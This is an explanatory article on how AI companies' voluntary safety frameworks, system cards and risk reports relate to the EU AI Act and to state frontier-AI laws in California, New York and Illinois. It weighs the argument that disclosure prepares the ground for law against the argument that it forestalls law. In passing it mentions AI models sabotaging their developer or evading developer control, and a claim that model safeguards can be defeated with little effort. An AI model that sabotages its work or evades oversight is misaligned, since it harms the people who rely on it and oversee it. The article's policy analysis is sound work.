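# Voluntary safety disclosure by AI companies and its influence on regulation and industry standards

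## What AI companies publish about safety, and which laws now require it

Voluntary safety disclosure is the practice of AI companies publishing, without being legally required to, how they test their models for dangerous abilities, what the tests find and which safeguards they apply. Most of it comes from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The practice took its present form in 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states adopted rules that call for similar documents, which raises the question of whether the voluntary documents shaped the rules. One view is that disclosure makes regulation easier by giving legislators an existing practice to write into law. Another is that disclosure weakens or replaces regulation, because legislators who see companies acting have less reason to act themselves. A third is that companies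 and legislators drew separately on the same research and fears, so the similarity between their documents is weak evidence of influence in either direction.

### The documents around one model's release

Suppose OpenAI trains a new model under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and releases it in California early in 2026, just after the state's frontier AI law took effect. Four kinds of document are relevant.

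A safety framework is a company's published policy, written before the model it is applied to, on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and quotes OpenAI's at length. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For each field, it sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the scenarios of harm on which the thresholds are based. All twelve frameworks provide for safeguards on released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

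Before releasing a model, the company tests it against its thresholds. Anthropic's biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices, an attempt to have it automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions. A company uses results like these to make a capability classification, which is its own declaration that a model has reached, or may have reached, one of its thresholds. OpenAI rated two 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, "medium" on its earlier scale because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats.

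A system card is published with a model and describes the capabilities, safety tests and safeguards of that model alone. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a "transparency report" before or at release. In this report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A company can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card.

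Companies publish risk reports on a regular schedule, and each report covers more than a single model release. In it, the company makes a case for how much risk its models pose overall, given their capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its own models. SB 53 has an only partly similar requirement, under which large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The statute exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

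SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years. The transparency report need only contain summaries, so a company can withhold test questions and raw results without redacting anything. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026), an opinion article on the European rules, argues that developers make consequential choices about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule compels them to disclose these as choices.

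The company does most of the checking itself when it releases a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to tests or audits by outside bodies, but does not require it to commission any. No state official approves the classification or the card. After release, the Attorney General can sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

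### If-then commitments

The central part of a safety framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a given safeguard if a model reaches a given capability threshold. One example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes in full. A model reaches it if it gives "novices", whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until robust safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to have appropriate security controls in place while it develops the model.

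OpenAI compares new models with a baseline fixed at a particular date. If it compared them with whatever else was on the market, a model could pass merely because competitors had already released something as dangerous. The "Critical" level, above "High", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that could themselves complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. At that level, safeguards are required during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model.

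Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave the company to judge both parts of the promise. Companies also set different thresholds. The closest one in Anthropic's policy, as it stood at the end of 2025, concerned significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds both to make or obtain and to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and classify them differently while each following its own framework.

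Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework now risks a civil penalty. The developer still chooses the thresholds and may change them, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

### From model cards to safety frameworks

The earliest forerunner of these documents was the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in a paper they posted in 2018 and presented in 2019. A model card was a short document describing a model's intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. It mainly addressed concerns about bias and use in unsuitable settings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, extended the idea of a public document for each release to cover dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around the model.

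Safety frameworks came later the same year. METR dates the first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. METR says it introduced the concept that year, so it is not a disinterested source on this history. Its first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three.

By then, governments had encouraged the practice. At the AI Seoul Summit of governments and companies in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework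 for AI on its devices, and the remaining six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Counts made after December 2025 no longer measure voluntary publication alone, because since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, whether or not they had signed a voluntary commitment. European rules have a similar effect. Mistral AI, one of the six, has since been listed as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter commits companies with sufficiently advanced models to adopt a framework.

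### The laws that now ask for such documents

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". ISMS.online, a vendor of compliance software, puts the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure.

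The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary. Signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it by other means. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the Act's duties apply from August 2025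 and enforcement begins a year later.

The three state laws have the same basic structure. Each applies to "frontier developers", who train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places most requirements on "large" ones, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report with little more than a contact address, a release date, supported languages and intended uses, and must also report critical safety incidents. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime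 without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses these figures (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026), but some summaries still give different ones. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law-firm memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), gives New York's threshold as a hundred people. The act's duties follow California's almost item by item, including the clause that accepts a system card (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The penalties are heavier for repeated violations (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026), and developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

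Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, says the law largely follows those of California and New York but adds an annual independent third-party audit, the first that a US state AI law has required. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the version that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

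cash.ch, in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, reports the European penalty, which is the only one of the four that grows with the size of the company.

| Rule | Date of effect | Who is covered | Core duty | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (above 10^25 operations) | Evaluate models, mitigate systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model; the Code adds a safety framework | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Future of Life Institute; CSET; cash.ch |
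| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report for each model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers register with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York State Senate; Public.Law |
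| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, with an annual independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Levi and colleagues; WSGR Data Advisor |

For a developer just above the $500 million line, California's maximum comes to 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for each violation.

Of the four kinds of document, the state laws strictly require large developers to produce only the safety framework. A system card is nearly compulsory, because it is the easiest way to deliver the required transparency report. The laws require a capability classification indirectly, since developers must define thresholds and summarise assessment results. A public risk report on all of a company's models remains voluntary.

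Enforcement was at an early stage in December 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another set, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright. In New York, a registration portal is open, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks that companies submit, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

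Congress could still pass a law that overrides the state laws, which is known as federal pre-emption. As of late November, the main attempts at pre-emption had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the same areas the state laws cover. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is reworking it to override only less stringent state laws.

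### What "shaping regulation" can mean

Company documents could have influenced whether these laws passed, what they contain, how strict they are or how officials enforce them. Influence on one of these does not imply influence on the others.

The claim that voluntary documents helped a statute pass means that the statute would have failed or come later without them. The opposite view is that disclosure weakens regulation through forestalling, in which voluntary action makes a law less likely or weaker. Both views depend on a guess about what a legislature would otherwise have done, and there are few records of laws that never passed.

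Content is easier to study, because anyone can compare a safety framework with a statute. People who think that disclosure prepares the way for regulation rely most on this comparison. Those who think that the frameworks and the laws have common causes can accept every similarity in wording and still deny that the wording came from the companies.

How strict a law is depends on its deadlines, its penalties and who checks compliance. The New York and California laws list nearly the same duties, but one gives companies five times as long as the other to report an incident. A company could supply the terms a law uses and also succeed in keeping the law's fines low, so a finding about a law's content does not show how strict it is.

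Documents that companies publish can also influence how a law is enforced after it passes. California and New York require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry consensus best practices", but neither statute lists those practices. An official judging one company's framework may well look at what its competitors publish. California's law is less than a year old and New York's is not yet in effect, so there is little record of whether officials do this.

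## The case that voluntary disclosure prepares the ground for regulation

The people who first promoted safety frameworks said they wanted laws to follow. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic released the first such policy. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented the policies as practice for later rules. It hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outside groups would then compare and criticise the policies while companies worked out how to run tests and improve safeguards. Regulators could later start from those practices and hire the people who had carried them out. METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, so it did not expect regulators simply to copy companies.

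Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case to governments in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called such policies a "prototype" for regulation and said they were not meant to replace it. He hoped governments would build testing and auditing regimes from the best elements of each company's policy. Both statements predate the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, so they are good evidence of what the promoters intended, though not of what the policies achieved.

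Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he recalls three goals. The first was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since falling short of a public standard would embarrass them. The second was to create a testbed for regulation, since a law requiring a safeguard would be easier to pass and carry out if many developers had adopted it or agreed that it was important. The third was to build wider agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal.

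Karnofsky hoped that company practice would become a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and thought that voluntary practice might be the best available if political will was weak. The hope is hard to test, because a strict law would confirm it and a lax one could be blamed on weak political will.

Anthropic (2026) described the "theory of change" behind its policy when it published version 3.0 in February. It had hoped that the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as requirements, and that competitors would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. It had also planned to use evidence from models that reached its capability thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act. It had hoped to be coordinating with governments by the time models needed safeguards too difficult for one company to implement alone.

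Anthropic judges that the policy led it to build stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It says the principles behind these frameworks "helped to inform" early AI policy, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code. It is less satisfied with the thresholds, which proved ambiguous, and with government action on safety, which was slow.

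These accounts suggest four ways in which a company's practice could help bring about a law.

### Showing that a practice is feasible

A legislator who proposes a new safety duty can expect companies to object that it is unworkable or too expensive. The objection is weaker if a competitor already does what the duty would require and remains in business. Karnofsky reports that the people in his policy discussions care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry.

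Anthropic's main example is ASL-3, the third of the "AI Safety Levels" in its policy. The part of ASL-3 that covers released models is mainly intended to stop people with modest resources from using them to make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and says it did so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

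Karnofsky says this required staff to build the classifiers into production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like its policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. One reader replied to his post that roughly ten hours' work could still defeat the safeguards of basically any model, though the reader admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours. If that reader is right, Anthropic showed that a company can run the safeguard despite the work involved, but did not show that the safeguard is effective.

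Anthropic's post gives no figure for the cost, so a legislator would have to trust that it is "reasonable". Amodei was more specific in 2023 about the time spent writing the policy, saying that he gave it 10–20% of his time for three months and that one of his co-founders gave it half. Together that is about two months of full-time work, not counting other staff or any safeguard. The state laws require large developers to publish a framework, which is the cheaper of the two practices, but none of them requires classifiers.

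A voluntary trial can also identify duties that a law should leave out. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95% of its compliance effort. He says Anthropic has had this problem several times with its own voluntary frameworks. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may have led it to underinvest in more ordinary security work. A company can correct such a mistake in its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

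Confirming that feasibility influenced a law would require legislators or their staff to cite a company's experience as a reason they thought a requirement was workable. It would be further evidence if they had dropped a comparable requirement because no company had tried it. Karnofsky's report of his discussions comes closest to such evidence, but he doesn't name any legislator or bill.

### Supplying categories and wording

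Someone drafting a law on a new technology has to decide what to regulate and what to call it. A published safety framework gives them categories, such as capability thresholds and evaluations, and terms that companies already understand.

The clearest statement from a lawmaker comes from Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025), a press release from his office, says that the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. His office issued it while the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, so Wiener had good reason to present the new one as little more than existing practice. The release also says that SB 53 enacts the recommendations of a group of experts whom Newsom had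 convened.

It can be hard to tell who borrowed a term from whom. In September 2023, days before Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 294, a bill that would have made AI labs "practice responsible scaling". According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, labs would have had to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to safety risks. The British government was advocating "Responsible Capability Scaling" around the same time, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed. Amodei credited the idea of responsible scaling policies to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that then included METR.

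Wiener's office therefore cannot have taken the phrase from Anthropic's published policy, although it might have come across it in drafts or conversations. METR said it had been consulting several parties on the idea. A nonprofit, a company and two governments were all using nearly the same words within a few weeks, as one would expect if they had common sources. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reports that Wiener said his next bill, SB 1047, drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

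Similar wording would be stronger evidence if a distinctive term appeared first in a company's document and then in a law, with no earlier common source. Dated drafts, letters between companies and legislative staff, or a drafter's account of which documents were used would settle the matter more directly.

### Giving outsiders evidence

Companies can test their models before release, when few outsiders have access to them. If they publish the results, legislators and experts can learn about a danger before it causes harm. Amodei says this was why Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025. In his view, the risks were too uncertain for detailed rules, so companies should first disclose their tests, safety procedures and incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write laws aimed at the most serious risks.

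A California working group used companies' voluntary reports in this way. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In its final report of June 2025, which Wiener's office quotes, the group found growing evidence that AI models add to the risks of novices making weapons and of people losing control of AI. It said that companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Wiener's office says these companies include OpenAI and Anthropic.

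In this case, each step from company disclosure to law is documented. Companies published test results, the working group cited their reporting, and Wiener presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. But the group did not endorse any particular bill. It might have recommended the same measures without the companies' reports, since it had other evidence and Newsom had already asked it for workable "guardrails".

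A better test would be to compare the group's March 2025 draft with the final version. The group says the evidence grew between the two, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May. If the group strengthened a recommendation between March and June and gave a company's results as the reason, that would show that disclosure changed the experts' advice. It would be even stronger evidence if a legislator changed position after reading such results.

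### Reducing opposition and binding competitors

Suppose one company spends $10 million a year on evaluations and system cards, and a competitor spends nothing. A law that requires both to do this work adds only some paperwork and legal risk for the first company. The competitor takes on the same paperwork and risk, and must also spend the $10 million. The first company has little reason to oppose the law and some reason to support it.

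Anthropic (2025) reasoned much like this when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and pointed to its own policy and system cards and to the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It warned that companies with increasingly powerful models could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and said the law would create a "level playing field" where disclosure was mandatory.

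Anthropic also wanted the bill to go further, by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and by giving regulators the power to update the rules. It would have preferred a federal law, but was unwilling to wait for one. These requests suggest that Anthropic thought a law could require more than the company was already doing, though a company risks little by asking for a stricter law when the legislature is about to vote on a milder one.

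Other companies were less enthusiastic. *What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but emphasised the importance of federal pre-emption. Both already had safety frameworks, so their lack of opposition fits the idea that companies are less likely to oppose rules that resemble their existing practice. But their interest in pre-emption shows that companies can accept the content of a state law while wanting Congress to override it.

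This explanation fits SB 1047 less well. OpenAI opposed that bill in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the bill only required AI labs to perform safety evaluations they had already publicly committed to. If he was right, a company could make a public commitment and still oppose a law that would enforce it. Anthropic, which had mixed views on SB 1047, says that SB 53 works through disclosure, whereas the earlier bill suffered from "prescriptive technical mandates". Companies may therefore have accepted SB 53 because it required less of them, regardless of what they were already doing.

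Comparing several companies' positions on the same bill could help separate the two explanations. If existing practice matters, the companies that already do most of what the bill requires should lobby against it least, in private as well as in public. Companies that want to bind competitors should support clauses that burden their rivals more than themselves.

### Who makes these claims

Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. In the same post, Anthropic claimed to have influenced the laws and announced that it was dropping its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Crediting the old policy with good results helped the company defend its record while making that change. Anthropic names the three sets of rules but does not say who used the policy in drafting any of them. Amodei goes further and says that Anthropic was "helping to pass"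 SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the state's governor had not yet signed when Amodei wrote. His claim is about lobbying, which could have helped even if nobody in the legislature had read a safety framework.

Karnofsky says his views are his own, but he led the work on version 3.0. Another Anthropic employee wrote the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, which calls good policies of this kind "basically necessary as a first step".

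Outside sources support this case but give little detail. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, make the strongest claim, that company frameworks "served as a foundation" for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Their footnotes to that sentence explain the role of the EU's Code and mention the separate document that Anthropic uses to comply with the laws, but they don't trace how the rules were drafted. Brookings says that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies "already claim to follow", which describes similarity rather than influence. Wiener's press release quotes Jessica Newman, a UC Berkeley researcher speaking in a personal capacity, as saying that the law builds on companies' voluntary commitments, but his office selected that quotation to support the bill.

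Wiener's statement is the most useful of these because he wrote SB 53 and does not work for a company, but he was describing the bill to a governor he needed to persuade. An account given by legislative staff after the vote, and supported by drafts of the bill, would be better evidence than any of these statements.

### What supporters of this view concede

Karnofsky admits that the laws have adopted only part of what he hoped for. A requirement to have something like a responsible scaling policy is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing, but he thinks no legislature has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. METR's original list of what a good policy needs included readiness to pause, so the laws have left out one of its main elements.

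Anthropic now says that the laws it supported are insufficient. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes giving governments the power to block dangerous models and requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. Anthropic had begun publishing risk reports four months earlier, under its own new policy. This makes it possible to observe the testbed idea from the start. If other companies begin to publish such reports and a legislature then requires them, citing that experience, the case for influence will be much stronger than it is for the existing laws.

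Karnofsky explains the gap between the policies and the laws by saying that, in the present political climate, it is much easier for a law to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does. This supports the view that disclosure prepares the ground for regulation, because each new voluntary practice becomes something a legislature can require. He now hopes that companies will do more and more to reduce risk without slowing themselves down, and that laws will gradually make those practices compulsory.

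The same rule also supports the view that voluntary action weakens regulation. If legislators can easily require only what companies already do, companies can keep a costly safeguard out of the law by not adopting it. For example, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has moved its more demanding security standard, meant to stop foreign state-level attackers from stealing model weights, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. A legislator who wanted to require that standard could now cite one fewer company's commitment.

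Karnofsky thinks the rule may not last, and wants company policies to keep recommending safeguards that no company can adopt alone. The legislators who wrote the three state laws have meanwhile gone back to asking for voluntary action. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on AI companies in September to agree to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent verification. None of their laws requires companies to slow down.

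## The case that voluntary disclosure weakens or replaces regulation

Critics objected to safety frameworks as a basis for law within weeks of the first one appearing. The agenda for the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, included "responsible capability scaling", which meant that companies should develop their most advanced models under a set of guidelines. Stacey and Milmo reported in *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* that Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety research company Conjecture, believed heads of government were about to agree to a style of regulation that would let companies go on developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked.

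In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments "an inappropriate and insufficient response" to the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They wanted a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system, a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI, and a requirement that companies show that risks were acceptably low. Both worked for Control AI, a campaign group formed a month before the summit. Miotti also worked for Conjecture, so his criticism and Leahy's are not independent.

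Groups with other concerns also wanted binding rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* asked for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures", and cited aerospace and carmaking as industries where safety rules had helped innovation.

Some supporters of the frameworks partly agreed. Paul Christiano, who had been refining and promoting the idea of responsible scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that companies' voluntary adoption of them was no substitute for regulation. The two sides disagree about whether publishing a voluntary policy makes an adequate law more or less likely.

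### False reassurance

Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, gives the most detailed explanation of how a published policy could mislead legislators. Campos argues that if one company's framework would keep risks very low and another's would not, a legislator would struggle to tell them apart, because the difference lies in technical details and neither company quantifies the remaining risk. Companies would lobby for the weaker version by arguing that a pause is unrealistic or bad for innovation. Legislators would probably "buy the bad misleading version" because it appears to offer safety without any sacrifice of capability.

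He thinks the name makes this worse, because "responsible scaling" implies that companies will keep building larger models whatever the tests find. He proposed calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a warning to each that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

Campos also objects that companies define the risk and then grade themselves against their own definition. Anthropic's 2023 policy described a model at ASL-3 as "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world by copying itself. Campos asks whether that means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. Without such a figure, nobody could say after an accident whether the company had misjudged the risk or been unlucky.

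Other reviewers of the 2023 policies found the same gap. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommended above all that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* judged that "none are close to adequate", and noted that the British government had not even asked companies for independent risk assessments. In 2026, Martino Lena complained that no European rule makes developers disclose their choices about what counts as a conclusive test, which suggests that the problem has persisted after the change from voluntary policies to law.

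Campos preferred to start from the general risk-management standards of the International Organization for Standardization, and he was working in standards bodies at the time. He concedes that experts from other industries think those standards are weak. He also had no rigorous estimate of the risk. He informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew, who were likely to share his concerns, and several put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1%.

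In reply, one reader agreed with Campos that the existing policies were insufficient, but argued that putting such policies into law would make better regulation easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities. Campos thought there would be too little time for that. The state laws passed so far support the reader's view on timing. California acted in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois passed a similar law with an annual outside audit, which addresses part of the complaint about self-grading. But none of these laws sets an acceptable level of risk or specifies when a company must stop, which supports Campos's criticism of their substance.

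### The forestalling model

The critics assume that reassured people will stop pressing for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this assumption formally in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, political campaigns take money and effort. If companies voluntarily restrain themselves, a law would improve less, so a campaign may no longer be worth the money and effort to the people who would run it. The model adapts an older one in which an established business invests heavily to make its market unprofitable for a newcomer. Here the newcomer is the public entering politics, and companies keep the public out by making it better off.

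Suppose a safety law would be worth 100 to its advocates, and a campaign for it costs 30 and has a 40% chance of success. The expected gain is 40% of 100, or 40, which is more than the cost, so they campaign.

Now suppose that companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 50. The law would add only another 50, so the expected gain from campaigning falls to 20 and no campaign starts. The public is still better off, because it gets 50 for certain instead of a 40% chance of 100 and avoids the cost of the campaign.

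The result changes if the measures appear to be worth 50 but are worth only 5. The advocates make the same calculation as before and do not campaign, so the public is left with 5. If the advocates had known the true value, they would have campaigned, because they would have expected a gain of 38 (40% of the missing 95).

| Voluntary measures | What a law appears to add | Expected gain from a campaign costing 30 | Does a campaign start? | Expected result for the public, less campaign costs |
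|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | Yes | 10 |
| Worth 50, and advocates know it | 50 | 20 | No | 50 |
| Worth 5, and advocates know it | 95 | 38 | Yes | 13 |
| Worth 5, but advocates believe 50 | 50 | 20 | No | 5 |

With these numbers, companies can prevent a campaign by delivering anything above 25. The public still does better than it would with a campaign, provided outsiders can measure what the companies deliver. Otherwise, companies can save money by delivering less and describing it well. The dispute about AI disclosure therefore depends largely on whether anyone outside a company can verify the claims in its documents.

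The example holds the chance of success at 40%, which supporters of disclosure would dispute because they think published frameworks make a law easier to pass. If measures worth 50 also raised the chance of success to 70%, the expected gain from a campaign would be 35 and the advocates would go ahead. Both sides can use the same model and disagree about which effect is larger.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on data about toxic chemicals. Where membership of conservation groups grew, which they took as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, companies cut their toxic releases. This is evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show whether their response prevents the law. The cuts were also real reductions in pollution, whereas an AI safety framework describes what a company does or intends to do, so its value to the public depends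 much more on whether the description is true.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have studied the results of an unverified voluntary programme in another dangerous industry, chemical manufacturing. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created the programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. A few years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

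Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and nobody from outside had to check the results. By the time of the first large study, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

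In that study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year, they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

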